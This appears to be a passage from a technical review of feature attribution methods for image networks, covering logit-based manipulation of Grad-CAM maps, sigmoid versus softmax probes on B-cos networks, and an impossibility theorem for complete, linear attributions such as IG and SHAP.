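*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that someone could deliberately add g to manipulate attributions. It describes a VGG19 classifier altered without changing its softmax outputs. Grad-CAM maps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whereas maps computed from its probabilities did not change.

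The problem also affects tests of attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests record changes in probability or accuracy, because a change in the logit may come from g. The previous section's single-deletion benchmark for photographs measures the drop in the correct class's logit, so its results for softmax networks depend partly on g, which has no effect on their predictions.

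### How far sigmoid training helps

B-cos networks use a sigmoid for each class instead of a softmax. The sigmoid maps logits one-to-one to probabilities, so adding a nonzero function to a logit changes its probability, which removes the ambiguity in the logit itself.

Training with sigmoid outputs doesn't determine how the logit divides among the features. Böhle and colleagues found that a B-cos ResNet-18 with sigmoid outputs still highlighted image borders. Training also constrains the logit only weakly where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Raising a wrong class's logit from −10 to −8 increases the loss by only about 0.0003, so a shared term of that size adds very little to the loss on images the network already classifies confidently.

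Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, measured how much the choice of loss affects attributions. They froze pretrained image networks and trained only a new linear classification layer, called a probe, on top. A probe gives each class k a weight vector wₖ and computes the logit wₖᵀa from the frozen features a. Adding the same vector Δw to every wₖ adds Δwᵀa to every logit, so the softmax loss is the same for both probes. In one example, two such probes gave the same predictions for every image, but their relevance propagation maps for the same class scored 65.7 percent and 11.9 percent on the grid pointing game.

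They then trained probes with each loss on the same frozen networks. The table gives grid scores for networks that used three different methods to learn their features without labels.

| | B-cos map, softmax loss | B-cos map, sigmoid loss | Ordinary network, softmax loss | Ordinary network, sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 48% | 81% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 43% | 71% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 43% | 80% | 52% | 92% |

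The maps for the ordinary networks come from relevance propagation. Each pair of networks differs only in its last layer, so the gains of 18 to 40 points come from the loss alone. Accuracy need not fall much, since it changed by between −1.2 and +0.4 points for three vision transformers. However, Gradient × Input and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks.

These results make it more likely that the loss explains part of the B-cos networks' lead over standard networks on the grid test. The loss can't explain the gap between the contribution map and IG on the same B-cos network, since both methods explain the same logits.

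### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict how a change in the input would change the output. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that complete and linear attribution methods, including IG and SHAP (a widely used method based on Shapley values), can do no better than random guessing at such predictions.

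In their setting, a user wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. The user sees only the attribution and must choose between two candidate behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the user's chance of being right when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both.

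The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, and it is linear in the sense that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either candidate way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

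Under these conditions, every rule for choosing satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule based on the attribution guarantees a better trade-off than guessing.

Two models with a single feature show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at x = 1. Every complete method gives the feature a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1 in both models, yet a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof extends this to the general case. However a model behaves near the input, its behaviour between there and the baseline can produce any score.

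The theorem concerns worst cases, so attributions could still work well on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that for a broad range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope at x = 1 in 25 to 50 percent of cases.

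They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. IG generally did worse with a zero baseline (the mean of the normalised tabular data) than with a baseline of each feature's minimum. X-Gradient also uses a zero baseline, but these experiments tested ordinary networks.

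Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question precisely and then answer it by running the model on changed inputs. For one feature, suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a range δ. They prove that n random trials can detect it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

without false alarms. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.2, eleven trials give a 91 percent chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90 percent.

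### Whether homogeneous networks escape the theorem

Neither Bilodeau and colleagues nor Hesse and colleagues discuss how the theorem applies to X-DNNs, so this is an inference from the mathematics. X-DNNs don't meet the theorem's third condition. The one-feature counterexample requires the function to bend between the baseline and the input, but a homogeneous function of degree 1 is linear there.

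X-Gradient scores on an X-DNN are complete, and they also reveal the gradient, which can't be recovered from IG scores on an ordinary network. Dividing a feature's X-Gradient score by its value gives the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, as long as the value isn't zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient reliably distinguishes features that matter from features that don't, whereas complete and linear methods in general can't.

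For larger changes, the problem remains. Compare two bias-free networks:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁

G(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 10 ReLU(x₁ − 1.1x₂)

At (1, 1), the ReLU is off, so both networks output 1, with a gradient and attributions of (1, 0). Raising x₁ to 1.2 turns the ReLU on. F rises to 1.2, but G falls to 0.2.

F and G have the same attributions, but the better direction to move x₁ can differ between them. Suppose someone wants a higher output and can move x₁ by up to 0.2 in either direction. F averages 1.1 over the increases and 0.9 over the decreases, so increasing x₁ is better on average. G averages 0.85 over the increases and 0.9 over the decreases, so decreasing x₁ is better on average.

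Homogeneity places almost no limit on how the output responds when one feature changes and another stays fixed. For any piecewise linear function g, the function

F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ g(x₁/x₂)

has degree 1 for positive x₂, and a bias-free ReLU network can compute it. With x₂ held at 1, it is simply g(x₁). The two X-Gradient scores are then x₁g′(x₁) and g(x₁) − x₁g′(x₁). Together they determine the height and slope of g at the current input, but they contain no information about where g bends. If two candidate behaviours have the same height and slope there, a user who sees only the scores has to guess between them.

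The theorem doesn't apply to B-cos contribution maps because they aren't linear in the sense it requires. In the three-unit network, for example, the map for a function of x₁ alone gave credit to x₂. The maps also lack the guarantee for small changes, because dividing their scores by the input values gives the detached row rather than the gradient. Users who need the gradient can compute it with a second, ordinary backward pass.

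Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that standard attributions can fail on very simple functions of one correlated group and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This result holds for any type of model, including bias-free ones.

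### The model's own computation

Defenders of built-in explanations can reply that the maps at least describe what the network does. Böhle and colleagues stress that W(x) is the matrix the model effectively applies to the input to compute its outputs. LIME, by contrast, fits a separate linear model to the network's outputs around the input, and the fit can be poor.

The reply also gives a reason to reject implementation invariance. If the aim is to describe a computation, two networks that compute x₁ in different ways should get different explanations. In the three-unit network, terms containing x₂ add 1.28 to the output at (3, 4). The map correctly describes that addition, even though x₂ has no overall effect.

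The network computes the weights W(x) from the input, but the attribution map leaves out that step, so it doesn't show how the output would change without a given feature.

This defence also applies beyond B-cos networks, because the matrices Golden computed for unmodified language models also summarise a computation those models perform.

Exactness guarantees that the numbers in an attribution map come from the network's own calculation, but not that the network would change its answer if a watermark were removed from an X-ray. A hospital can test this more directly by removing the watermark and running the network again, ideally after training it on images with missing regions so that the edited X-ray isn't unfamiliar.
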